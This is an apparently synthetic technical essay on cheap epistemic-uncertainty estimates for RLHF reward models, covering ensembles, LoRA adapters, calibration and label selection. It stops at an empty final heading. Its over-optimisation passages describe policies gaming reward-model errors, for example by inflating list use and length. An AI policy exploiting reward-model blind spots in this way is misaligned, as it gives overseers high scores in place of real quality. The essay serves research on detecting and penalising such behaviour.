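# Cheap Estimates of Epistemic Uncertainty in Large Reward Models

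## What it means for a reward model to be unsure

A reward model is a language model that assigns a numerical score to an answer, given the prompt. Developers train it on human comparisons, in which a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The reward model then replaces the rater in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train chat assistants. During RLHF, a second language model, the policy, produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. This lets developers score far more answers than any team of raters could read.

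Some of a reward model's scores are wrong, and the score alone doesn't show which. A model may give 3.2 to an answer much like thousands in its training data, and also to an answer unlike any of them. Someone who can afford only a few thousand more human labels would rather use them on the unfamiliar answers. To find those answers, researchers estimate the model's epistemic uncertainty, which comes from too little relevant training data and can be reduced with more labels. The textbook method is to train the whole model several times and measure how much the copies' scores differ, but this takes a lot of compute when each copy has billions of parameters. Other methods need less compute, but what they should estimate is less obvious for reward models than it seems, so it helps to settle that first.

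### From comparisons to scores

To build a reward model, developers usually start with a pretrained language model and remove its last layer, which predicts the next word. The remaining layers, called the backbone, turn a prompt and answer into a vector called an embedding. A small new component, the head, maps the embedding to the reward r(x, y) for prompt x and answer y. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) uses a single linear map as the head in some of its reward models and a set of small multilayer networks in another.

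Raters supply choices and the head outputs numbers, so something has to connect the two. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. It gives the preference probability, the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer y to answer y′, as

p = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Training minimises the average, over all comparisons, of

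−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where y⁺ is the answer the rater chose and y⁻ the one the rater passed over. If the model gave the chosen answer a probability of 0.9, that comparison adds about 0.11 to the loss. If it gave 0.1, the comparison adds 2.3, and the resulting update pushes the two rewards apart nine times as hard.

A recorded choice doesn't show how strong the preference was. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that a preference of 51% and a preference of 99% enter the loss as the same hard label. With one vote per comparison, a reward model can learn that raters are split on some kind of question only from the pattern of votes across many similar comparisons.

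### The cycle of labeling and retraining

Developers rarely fit a reward model once and leave it alone. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, write the usual practice out as a loop:

1. The current policy produces two answers to each prompt in a set.
2. Raters pick the better answer in each pair.
3. Developers refit the reward model to the new comparisons, often together with the old ones.
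4. Reinforcement learning trains the policy against the refitted reward model, and the loop starts again.

The fourth step includes a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference policy, usually the one it started from. Without the penalty, optimizing for a high score can move the policy very far from the reference.

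Wolf and colleagues ran this loop for four rounds with 1,000 prompts a round. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the human raters, and the reward models in training had 70 or 160 million. They tracked over-optimisation, where the policy's score keeps rising while the quality of its answers does not. It shrank from round to round, but the gains flattened after about three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Refitting on the comparisons from every round worked better than refitting on the latest round or on a fixed-size sample. The models were small and the rater was simulated, so larger systems may need a different number of rounds.

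Rounds can be long or short. Asghari and colleagues compare an offline version, in which every label concerns answers from the starting policy, with a periodic version that retrains after every 400 batches of 64 prompts, and an online version that updates the reward model and the policy after each batch. Their labels are simulated too, by a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro. In all three versions, a person or a formula has to choose which pairs of answers to send to raters, and an uncertainty estimate is useful for making that choice. The online version requires a choice every 64 prompts, so a slow estimator would delay the whole training loop.

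### Why the answers drift away from the training data

Distribution shift is a difference between the answers a reward model scores and the answers in its training data. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) splits it into a prompt part, where users' prompts differ from the labeled ones, and a policy part, where the prompts are the same but the policy answers them differently.

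RLHF produces the policy part by design. Step 4 raises the probability of answers that score well, and some answers score well because the reward model is wrong about them. Training therefore pushes the policy towards the reward model's mistakes as well as towards good answers, and an answer that the starting policy would almost never have written can become common within one round.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) make this more precise in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Suppose developers fitted the best possible reward model to unlimited comparisons of the first policy's answers. On a later policy's answers, that model's loss would be at least as high as the loss of a model fitted to those later answers, and the two would typically be equal only at the first training step. The argument assumes that no setting of the reward model's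 parameters reproduces human preferences exactly, which seems safe. Buying more labels is therefore not enough to solve the problem, because the labels also have to cover the answers the policy gives now.

Their experiments support the diagnosis, though less strongly than the overall gain in win rate suggests. They reweighted the old comparisons towards answers that the current policy would be likely to give, refitted the reward model without new labels, and continued training the policy. In a summarization task with a 1-billion-parameter model, the policy's win rate against reference summaries rose from 62.9% to 73.6%, as judged by a larger reward model. But the method also moves the reference point of the KL penalty to the latest policy. In a single-seed ablation, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method reached 71.7%, so about two thirds of the gain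 came from moving the reference point rather than from improving the reward model.

The penalty holds the policy near its starting point whether or not the rewards further out are reliable, so it is no substitute for knowing where the reward model is weak. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) notes that developers want the policy to move away when they can be confident that the move is an improvement.

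The same team supplied the best early evidence that drift has a measurable effect. They trained 25 reward models per task on the same data, varying only the random seeds. On familiar data the models were nearly interchangeable. For the smallest size, mean accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts was 65.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. As reinforcement learning changed the policy, the models' rankings of its answers agreed less and less. Models from different pretraining runs disagreed on the best of 16 answers more than half the time. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, accordingly advises teams to watch for disagreement among verifiers during training, and for unusually high rewards that independent checks do not support.

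### Two sources of doubt

Disagreement between reward models is different from disagreement between people. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan et al., 2024) gives the standard account. Aleatoric uncertainty reflects the randomness of human preferences. Two raters may want different things, or one rater may choose differently on another day. More labels measure this variation more precisely but do not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty reflects what the reward model has not learned, and more labels reduce it.

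The law of total variance separates the two. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) credits its use for this purpose to Depeweg and colleagues (2018) and cautions that it suits numerical targets, since categories have no variance. A preference label passes that test once it is coded as 1 for "the rater prefers y" and 0 otherwise. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing uncertainty estimators for reward models, applies the law to exactly this label. Write p_k for the preference probability from model k, where the models are different plausible fits to the same data. Then

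variance of the label = variance of p_k across models + average of p_k(1 − p_k).

The first term is the epistemic part, since it would be zero if every plausible fit gave the same probability. The second is the aleatoric part, the coin-flip variance that would remain even if we knew which fit was right.

Take four models and two comparisons:

| Comparison | Preference probabilities | Average | Epistemic part | Aleatoric part | Total |
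|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Second | 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

In the second row, each probability lies 0.4 from the average, so the variance between models is 0.4² = 0.16, and each model's own coin-flip variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The totals match because the total variance of a yes-or-no label depends only on the average probability. Neither the average nor the total can therefore distinguish the two rows. In the first row, every model predicts that raters are evenly split, and a hundred more votes would come back roughly fifty-fifty. In the second, two of the models are badly wrong, and a handful of votes would show which two.

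Some researchers use entropy instead of variance. The first comparison then has a total entropy of 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. The second also has a total of 1 bit, of which 0.53 is epistemic and 0.47 aleatoric. The epistemic term here is the mutual information between the label and the model's parameters, which is how much we can expect to learn from one vote about which fit is right.

This arithmetic shows that a small reward margin, meaning a small gap between one reward model's scores for the two answers, is not a reliable sign that the model is unsure, although it is often used as one. A margin near zero means a preference probability near 0.5 and contains no information about how other plausible fits would score the pair. *RewardUQ* rightly lists margin-based measures as a separate category, because they leave out uncertainty about the reward itself. In the first comparison, a margin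 rule would send raters a pair even though the model would learn almost nothing from their votes. In the second, each of the four models has a margin of 2.2 in one direction or the other, so the rule would wrongly treat the pair as settled whichever model the developers had trained.

Three qualifications apply to the decomposition. The first row's zero holds only among those four models. Eisenstein and colleagues found cases where every member of a group made the same error, such as giving a high reward to a long reply that did not address the request, and no amount of comparing members would reveal it. Also, the estimate is noisy when there are few models. Hahami and colleagues put the relative error of a variance computed from five models at about 71%, assuming the scores follow a normal distribution. (Many implementations divide by the number of models minus one, which would turn the 0.16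 above into 0.21. The law of total variance holds exactly only with the plain average.)

Formulations differ in where they place rater noise. In the usual one, which *RewardUQ* adopts, all the randomness is in the rater's choice, and the reward is a fixed function that the model estimates imperfectly, so any spread in the reward is epistemic. Lou and colleagues instead train a head that outputs a mean and a variance for the reward, with the variance representing differences among human judgments. This noise pulls the predicted preference towards 0.5. The variance measures aleatoric uncertainty, so it would be a poor guide to which comparisons need labels. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, they train three of these models and measure how far apart their scores are.

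*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures annotation noise directly by collecting several annotations of the same item and treating their spread as aleatoric uncertainty. It treats disagreement among an ensemble of value networks as epistemic uncertainty. This separates the two cleanly but requires paying for several annotations of each item.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

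The quantities discussed so far are preference probabilities. Many estimators work on single scores instead, which creates a difficulty that ordinary classifiers and regression models do not have.

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so adding 10 to every reward for one prompt changes neither the preference probabilities nor the training loss. More generally, Eisenstein and colleagues note that r(x, y) and r(x, y) + C(x) fit the data equally well for any function C of the prompt x. Because the comparisons don't determine C(x), its value depends on the random starting weights and the path of training. With a linear head on a fixed backbone, each comparison changes the head's weights in proportion to the difference between the two responses' embeddings, so anything the embeddings share, including information about the prompt, cancels.

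Suppose three reward models score two answers to the same prompt:

| | First answer | Second answer | Difference | Preference probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Model B | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Model C | −1 | −2 | 1 | 0.73 |

The models all give the same difference between the two answers' scores, and therefore the same preference probability, even though their scores for each answer vary widely, with a standard deviation of 3. So they agree completely on the only thing that comparisons can determine.

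The error grows when software computes other quantities from the single-score spreads. *RewardUQ* puts an interval around each answer's reward and derives bounds on the preference probability from the largest and smallest gap the two intervals allow. With intervals of one standard deviation either way, the gap in this example ranges from −5 to 7, so the preference probability ranges from 0.007 to 0.999, even though every model gives 0.73. The models' constants also distort other ways of combining scores. For example, the minimum across the three models, a common choice for cautious scoring, always comes from Model C here, only because its constant is low.

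A large shared constant can also hide real disagreement between models. If the constants have a standard deviation of 3, an answer on which the models otherwise agree will also have a standard deviation of 3. An answer with a real extra spread of 1, independent of the constants, will have a standard deviation of about 3.16. Ranking answers by standard deviation still works in principle, but five or ten models are far too few to detect a difference of 0.16.

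The same issue arises in the classical setting, where the model ranks a fixed list of items and an analyst has to impose a constraint to determine the scores. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) shows that the variance of an individual score depends on this constraint as well as on the data. For instance, setting one item's score to zero makes its variance zero regardless of the data. The paper recommends requiring all the scores to sum to zero, which gives the smallest total variance of any linear constraint.

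Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* that this makes estimating the uncertainty of single scores from comparison data an ill-posed problem. Even infinite data, they say, would not determine which of the equivalent reward models training returns, so there is no sensible prior for the scores. High variance across an ensemble may then reflect real ignorance, or members that settled on different but equivalent solutions. They make an exception for reward models that learn from ratings of individual answers, since a rating fixes the constant. The exception covers Lou and colleagues, who measure uncertainty as the largest gap between single scores but train on attribute ratings. Good ratings are scarcer than comparisons, though, and most reward models are trained without them.

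### Remedies, and how far they meet the objection

The most direct remedy is to compute the variance of the difference between the two rewards:

Var(r − r′) = Var(r) + Var(r′) − 2 Cov(r, r′).

In the example, the variance of the difference is 9 + 9 − 2 × 9 = 0, as it should be. Someone who stores only one standard deviation per answer and later adds the variances gets 18, and can't correct it because the covariance is lost. It is therefore better to keep every model's score for every answer and take differences within each model before computing the variance.

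The spread in reward differences across models can still be a misleading measure of uncertainty. Suppose two models give reward differences of 4 and 8 on one pair of responses, and −1 and 1 on another. The first pair has the larger standard deviation, 2.8 against 1.4, but its preference probabilities are 0.98 and 0.9997, so the models agree on the winner and nearly agree on the probability. On the second pair the probabilities are 0.27 and 0.73, so the models disagree on the winner. The variance of the preference probability correctly ranks the second pair as more uncertain. This variance is also the epistemic term in the law of total variance, and Asghari and colleagues compute it across the heads of their reward model. It seems a better default than the spread in reward differences for choosing which comparisons to label.

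A third approach tries to fix the single scores. Eisenstein and colleagues add a small multiple of (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))² to the training loss, which pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero. In the example, all three models would move to 0.5 and −0.5, and the false spread would disappear. The bounds in *RewardUQ* then work too, because each score in a centred pair has half the standard deviation of the difference, so the two standard deviations add up to the correct value. Adding variances is still wrong, but it now understates the variance of the difference by half instead of overstating it, because centred scores mirror each other and the sum leaves out their negative covariance.

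The centring penalty acts only on training prompts, so the models' constants may not stay aligned on new prompts, where the uncertainty estimate is most needed. *RewardUQ* calls centring crucial and often overlooked, yet its own search over settings for small-head ensembles chose a centring penalty of zero for three of the ten base models. All three used a second penalty that holds each head near its starting weights, which may have kept the constants from drifting much.

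Xu and colleagues drop single scores. Their model takes the prompt and both answers as one input and outputs one number for the pair, so there is no constant left to vary. They train it on each comparison in both orders to cancel any preference for whichever answer comes first. The output number represents aleatoric uncertainty, or how evenly raters would split, while a separate variance term that grows with distance from the training data represents epistemic uncertainty. They use only the variance term to decide when to consult a stronger and more expensive judge. On average, accuracy stayed within a percentage point of an ordinary pairwise model's. The drawback is that the method needs more model runs. Comparing four answers to a prompt with one another in both orders takes twelve runs, while scoring them singly takes four.

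Comparisons probably don't require the pairwise model that Xu and colleagues propose. Any constant C(x) cancels from the variance of the reward difference and from the variance of the preference probability, so equivalent reward models give identical values and the ambiguity they describe has no effect. A prior over the weights of an ordinary reward model does imply some arbitrary distribution over the constants, but that cancels too. The pairwise model has other advantages, such as representing preferences that no single ranking fits, but avoiding the constant is not a reason to use it.

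The objection still applies to anyone who wants an uncertainty for a single answer. Centring produces such a number, but it measures uncertainty relative to the convention that the rewards of the two answers in a pair average zero. It can be certain that an answer is better than one alternative but very uncertain how it compares with another. Since people label comparisons, anyone deciding what to label can usually avoid the problem by always specifying both answers. Many methods for training the policy also depend only on reward differences between answers to the same prompt.

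### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, when a well-calibrated reward model gives an answer a 0.8 probability of being preferred, raters choose that answer 80% of the time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that a single reward has no probabilistic meaning without another reward to subtract from it, so a single reward cannot be calibrated in this sense.

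The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the predictions into bins by stated probability, takes the absolute gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of comparisons. If half the comparisons fall in a bin with an average prediction of 0.8 and an observed frequency of 0.7, and the other half fall in a bin with no gap, the ECE is 0.05. Each comparison should be counted twice, once in each order with the label flipped, because the order of the answers is arbitrary.

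A low ECE is weak evidence about epistemic uncertainty. It is an average over one set of test comparisons, and it may not stay low if the policy changes. A reward model that assigned every pair a probability of 0.5 would also have an ECE of zero on a test set that contains each pair in both orders, even though it could not tell a good answer from a bad one.

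## Ensembles of whole models and of LoRA adapters

Using the law of total variance to estimate epistemic uncertainty requires several plausible fits to the same comparisons. A deep ensemble produces these fits by training several complete reward models. Most estimators that use less compute are attempts to imitate a deep ensemble.

### Training several complete reward models

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, set out a procedure that is still typical:

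1. Copy the pretrained language model once for each member of the ensemble.
2. Replace the last layer of each copy with a linear head, and give each head its own random starting weights.
3. For every comparison and every member, toss a fair coin and give the comparison a weight of 2 or 0. Keep the same weights on later passes through the data.
4. Fine-tune each copy, including the backbone, on its weighted comparisons.
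5. For a new pair of answers, compute each member's preference probability and take the variance across members.

Step 3 is a form of bootstrap resampling. The classical bootstrap draws a dataset of the original size with replacement, which leaves out about 37% of the items each time. The coin toss leaves out half, so any two members share about half of their training comparisons. If the prediction for some pair depends on a few comparisons, the members that were not trained on them will tend to give a different probability, and the variance for that pair will rise.

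The random heads are the other source of diversity. Each head sends different gradients into its backbone during fine-tuning, so the copies end up with different weights at every layer.

### Errors that every copy shares

Most older deep ensembles consisted of networks trained from scratch, so random initialization affected every layer. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, point out that fine-tuning removes most of this randomness because every member starts with the same pretrained weights.

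A little algebra shows why this matters. Suppose the true reward difference for a pair is d, and member k estimates it as

d_k = d + b + e_k,

where b is an error common to all members and e_k is member k's own error. The variance across members measures only the spread of the e_k. The common error b cancels, however large it is. Averaging the members doesn't remove it either, and adding more members of the same kind only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

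Anything the members share can contribute to b, including the pretrained weights, the architecture and the comparisons. Eisenstein and colleagues isolated the effect of the pretrained weights by pretraining five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Within each size, they changed only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model with five further seeds, so they could compare ensembles whose members differ in pretraining seed with ensembles whose members differ only in fine-tuning seed.

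The pretraining seed mattered more than the fine-tuning seed. When one reward model picked the best of several answers, models from the same pretraining run scored its pick higher than models from other runs did, and the gap did not disappear in larger models. Agreement from a model with the same pretraining is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is good. In a test that used 3-billion-parameter reward models to pick summaries, a larger reward model scored the picks above the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that differed in fine-tuning seed, and 90% with five that differed in pretraining seed.

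Ensemble members pretrained with different seeds still shared other errors. In a dialogue task, reinforcement learning against the ensemble raised the share of answers written as lists to about 50%, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data. Summaries doubled in length. Every member gave these habits high rewards, so the members disagreed little. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but that their members can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data.

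Almost nobody can afford to pretrain a large model five times to get an uncertainty estimate. It would be more practical to build the members on public models from different developers, which differ in training text and architecture as well as seed. The T5 results make this look promising, although they cover only differences in seed. Members from different families may also vary in overall quality, in which case some of the disagreement will simply reflect one weak member.

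### Gleave and Irving's negative result

The best-known attempt to use a full ensemble to choose which comparisons to label failed. Gleave and Irving used small versions of DeepMind's Gopher language model, with 117 million, 417 million and 1.3 billion parameters. They trained on 92,858 human comparisons of machine-written summaries of Reddit posts and tested on another 50,719. They also tested the models on unfamiliar material, using 2,284 comparisons of news summaries.

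In the main experiment, the 417-million-parameter model could request 4,096 labels. For each one, the software drew 16 comparisons at random from the training set and revealed the human label for one of them. The researchers tried four ways of choosing it:

- at random;
- by taking the comparison with a preference probability closest to 0.5;
- by Thompson sampling, which picks one ensemble member at random and takes the comparison to which that member assigns the highest reward;
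- by taking the comparison with the largest variance in preference probability across members.

Across five training seeds, none of the informed choices gave significantly higher test accuracy than random choice. The same was true with 1,024 labels, and on the news summaries.

The result could have come from bad uncertainty estimates, from a bad rule for using them, or from a dataset in which most comparisons are about equally informative. To test the estimates directly, Gleave and Irving trained one reward model on all the human labels and treated its probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on labels drawn from those probabilities, so they could measure each ensemble's error exactly. Finally, they computed the rank correlation between the ensemble's variance and its error, which would be 1 if both ranked the comparisons in the same order and 0 if they were unrelated.

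The correlation rose from 0.25 with 3 members to 0.36 with 42, and it was somewhat higher for larger models. Bootstrap resampling gave a small improvement that was not statistically significant. The averaged probabilities were still well calibrated, which illustrates why calibration is a poor measure of epistemic uncertainty.

Gleave and Irving concluded that the uncertainty estimates were poor and were probably the main reason for the failure. They suspected that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. In their view, staying close to the pretrained model makes it possible to learn from a few thousand labels but removes the diversity that an ensemble needs. They did not test this explanation by varying the pretrained model. They suggested pretraining the members separately, fine-tuning only the bias terms so that more members fit in memory, and using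 hypermodels, networks that turn random noise into the weights of another network.

The correlation of 0.36 is weaker evidence of poor estimates than it looks, because even a perfect estimator would not reach 1. It would give the typical size of the error on each comparison, but the actual error is a single random draw. If errors are normally distributed, and their standard deviation typically varies between comparisons by a factor of about 1.6 either way, the highest achievable rank correlation is about 0.4. The estimates could have been bad, or the comparisons could have differed little in epistemic uncertainty. In the second case, no method of choosing labels would have helped much.

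The experiment was also likely to miss a small benefit. With all 92,858 labels, the 417-million-parameter model agreed with raters only 61.8% of the time (95% confidence interval ±3 points), so a better choice of 4,096 labels could have improved accuracy only slightly. With five seeds, a difference of a point or two could easily go undetected. Gleave and Irving acknowledge that the fixed pool was another limitation, because freshly generated pairs of summaries might have been more informative.

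They also speculated that thousands of members might be enough, but this seems unlikely. Under a normal distribution, the relative error of a variance estimated from k members is √(2/(k − 1)), which is 100% for 3 members and 22% for 42. Using 42 members therefore already removes most of the sampling noise, and adding more of the same kind would not reveal an error that all members share.

The later T5 experiments confirmed that starting from the same pretrained model makes reward models more alike, but they measured the quality of the policy's answers rather than the value of labels. *RewardUQ* lists several papers from 2024 and 2025 that used other estimators to get more out of each label, so the null result does not hold for uncertainty-guided labeling in general. That result is still a good reason to include random choice as a baseline in any new experiment.

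### Replacing whole models with LoRA adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains a small correction to each of a model's large weight matrices and leaves the original matrices unchanged. If W is a pretrained matrix with d rows and k columns, member m of a LoRA ensemble uses

W_m = W + αB_mA_m,

where B_m has d rows and r columns, A_m has r rows and k columns, and α is a fixed scaling factor. The rank r is small, often 8 or 16. With rank 8, the correction to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix contains 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself. This works because fine-tuning tends to need few independent directions of change. *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024), which applies the idea mainly to image models, notes that ranks as low as one or two are sometimes competitive with much more expensive fine-tuning.

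All members share the backbone weights W. Each has its own adapters and, in a reward model, usually its own head. A computer can keep one copy of the backbone in memory and swap the adapters in and out, so an ensemble takes little more space than a single model.

Wang and colleagues tried this on LLaMA-13b, a language model with ten times as many parameters as Gleave and Irving's largest. They trained five rank-8 adapters from different random starts on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Averaging the adapters' predictions usually improved both accuracy and calibration over a single adapter, and worked better than an ensemble of last layers or dropout sampling. The improvement shows that the adapters differed, but not that their disagreement identifies the questions the model gets wrong, since averaging can improve calibration just by making overconfident predictions less confident.

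### Why random starts leave adapters alike

Developers usually give A_m random values and set B_m to zero. The product B_mA_m is then zero, so every adapted backbone computes exactly the same thing when training begins. Write G for the gradient of the loss with respect to the full matrix W. The gradient for A_m is αB_mᵀG, which is zero, so the first step changes only B_m. With ordinary gradient descent and step size η, the correction becomes

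−ηα²GA_mᵀA_m.

Each member therefore multiplies the same gradient G by its own random matrix A_mᵀA_m, which averages to a multiple of the identity over many random draws. So the adapters move the model's predictions in the same direction on average, even when their weights look very different. Separate random heads add some variety because G then also differs between members.

Adapters also stay close to their starting point. *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2026) relies on this to approximate the fine-tuned model linearly around the pretrained one. Under that approximation, members can disagree about two answers only through features that the backbone already distinguishes. If the backbone represents a correct date and a wrong one almost identically, no member will separate the two answers, and the ensemble's uncertainty estimate will be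 low. *ST-LoRA* (2026), a paper on farm image analysis, likewise describes a LoRA ensemble as exploring functions near the base model, with the rank controlling how much the members can express.

### The diversity penalty of Zhai and colleagues

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that random initialization alone did not give satisfactory uncertainty estimates for reward models. They attributed this to a lack of diversity and added a term to the training loss to make the adapters differ more.

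To compute the term for each adapted layer, the researchers stack the A matrices of all N members into one matrix with Nr rows. They want this matrix to have high rank, since identical members would only repeat the same r rows. Rank is hard to optimize directly, so the loss instead favours a high ratio of the matrix's nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values) to its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Dividing by the Frobenius norm prevents training from raising the value just by making the weights larger.

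For five adapters of rank 8, the ratio is √8, or about 2.8, if all five have the same A matrix and its rows are perpendicular and equally long. The ratio reaches its maximum of √40, or about 6.3, if all 40 rows of the five A matrices are perpendicular and equally long.

This penalty can hardly make the A matrices more diverse, because random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are already nearly perpendicular. For a layer 4,096 units wide, the randomly initialized A matrices start within 1% of maximum diversity. The penalty can only stop them from becoming alike during training. It also doesn't apply to the B matrices or the predictions, so members with perpendicular A matrices may still score every answer the same way.

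The evidence for it is mixed:

| Base model | Training method | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-330M | One fully fine-tuned model | 69.4% | 0.485 |
| OPT-330M | Five adapters | 69.7% | 0.480 |
| OPT-330M | Five adapters with the penalty | 69.7% | 0.481 |
| Llama2-7B | One fully fine-tuned model | 68.5% | 0.515 |
| Llama2-7B | Five adapters | 71.0% | 0.496 |
| Llama2-7B | Five adapters with the penalty | 72.0% | 0.485 |

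The penalty made no difference on the small model and added one point of accuracy on the large one, but there are no error bars, so the gain could be chance. The ECE values are so high that they probably reflect an unusual calculation rather than terrible calibration. Zhai and colleagues rescaled the reward differences so that the largest in the test set corresponded to 99% confidence, which would leave most of the other probabilities much closer to 50%.

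Their more relevant test measured the ensemble's uncertainty as reinforcement learning moved the policy away from its starting point. Without the penalty, uncertainty rose quickly until the KL divergence reached about 50, and after that it was of little use for judging whether the policy had gone too far. With the penalty, it rose gradually throughout, which is more useful. But each ensemble was used to train a different policy, so the two curves come from different sets of answers. Scoring the same answers with both ensembles would have been a fairer comparison.

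Zhai and colleagues also subtracted the uncertainty from the reward during reinforcement learning, which stopped over-optimisation in their summarisation task. This supports penalising the policy's reward by the ensemble's spread. It doesn't show that the nuclear norm helped, because the comparison runs, which still over-optimised, used the average reward of an ensemble trained with the same nuclear-norm penalty. Computing singular values also slows training, as Zhai and colleagues acknowledge.

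The way the method computes its loss may matter more than the penalty. It applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the average of the members' rewards, instead of applying it to each member and averaging the losses. Two members that give reward differences of −1 and 5 therefore have the same loss as two members that both give 2. Fitting the comparisons no longer forces the members to agree where there is plenty of data, so their disagreement is a much weaker sign of missing data. Computing a separate loss for each member avoids this problem, and *RewardUQ* does this for its LoRA ensembles.

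### Head-only, LoRA and full ensembles compared

In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared three ensemble designs, each with three members and based on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. The full ensemble consisted of three separately fine-tuned reward models. The head-only ensemble had three linear heads on one backbone, with the heads and backbone trained together. The LoRA ensemble gave each member its own adapter and head.

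Adapters alone performed badly because the backbone had never been trained to predict rewards. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the whole backbone with three heads on one set of comparisons, then trained the adapters and heads on a second set. This is sensible for accuracy but weakens the uncertainty estimates, because every member shares any mistake the backbone learns in the first stage.

They used each ensemble's average reward to pick the best of 50, 100 or 200 answers, and GPT-4 judged the picks against answers from an older model. The LoRA and full ensembles did best, and every ensemble beat a single reward model. In reinforcement learning, the full ensemble did not fit in memory, and the LoRA ensemble beat the head-only one.

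On MT-Bench, a test with two-turn conversations, the average scores were 4.35 for the LoRA ensemble, 4.20 for the head-only ensemble and 4.16 for the full ensemble, with uncertainties of 0.10 to 0.14. The LoRA and head-only scores are too close to rank with confidence. The full ensemble's score is puzzling, because the paper describes these as scores for policies trained by reinforcement learning but also says that such training was impossible with the full ensemble.

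Zhang and colleagues measured the quality of the chosen answers, which is only indirectly related to the quality of the uncertainty estimates. Subtracting a multiple of the members' standard deviation from the average reward worked about as well as using the average alone, which suggests that the uncertainty contributed little and that the ensemble helped by averaging out individual errors. The study is therefore good evidence that adapters can replace full copies for scoring answers, but weak evidence that they can replace them for finding the answers that need human labels.

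### Choosing the settings

Recent LoRA ensembles have similar settings, even when their purposes differ. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) uses one to estimate a language model's epistemic uncertainty by measuring how much the meaning of its answers varies between adapters.

| | Members | Rank | Passes through the data | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 5 | 8 | 20 | 0.00005 |
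| *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* | 5 | 8 | 1 | 0.00002 |
| *RewardUQ* | 8 | 16 | 1 | 0.0001 |

Five members are enough for averaging but rather few for ranking comparisons by disagreement. The relative error of the variance is 71% with five members, 53% with eight and 32% with twenty. When someone picks the highest-variance comparisons from a large pool, many of them will have come out high by chance. Extra adapters take little storage, so the time needed to run every answer through every member is usually what limits the size of the ensemble. Eight to ten members seems a reasonable starting point.

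A higher LoRA rank lets ensemble members differ more from the backbone and from one another, but also makes overfitting more likely when labels are scarce. The rank with the best accuracy may not give the best uncertainty estimates, so it helps to try two or three ranks and compare how well disagreement between members predicts errors on held-out comparisons.

The coin-toss method of resampling removes half the comparisons from each member's training data, which hurts most when there are few labels, and Gleave and Irving found no significant improvement from it. Training every member on all the data, with different heads, adapters and batch orders, is a sensible default. When resampling is used, it is better to draw whole prompts than single comparisons, because a member that misses one comparison may still see several near-duplicates from the same prompt.

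Regularization can preserve or destroy an ensemble's diversity. Wang and colleagues applied very strong weight decay to the B matrices, with a coefficient of 100 to 1,000 instead of the usual 0.01. This usually improved calibration but lowered accuracy. Such strong decay also pulls every member towards the same pretrained model, so it will tend to reduce their disagreement.

*RewardUQ* instead penalizes each member for moving away from its own random starting weights. This suits small heads, which start as different functions. It suits adapters less well, because B usually starts at zero, so all the adapted backbones start as the same function. A strong penalty would keep the backbones nearly identical and leave only the heads to disagree. The hyperparameter search in *RewardUQ* never selected the strongest of the three penalties it tried for LoRA ensembles, which fits this explanation. Its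 LoRA ensembles also include a small centring penalty, which anyone using the spread of single scores will need.

### Detecting a collapsed ensemble

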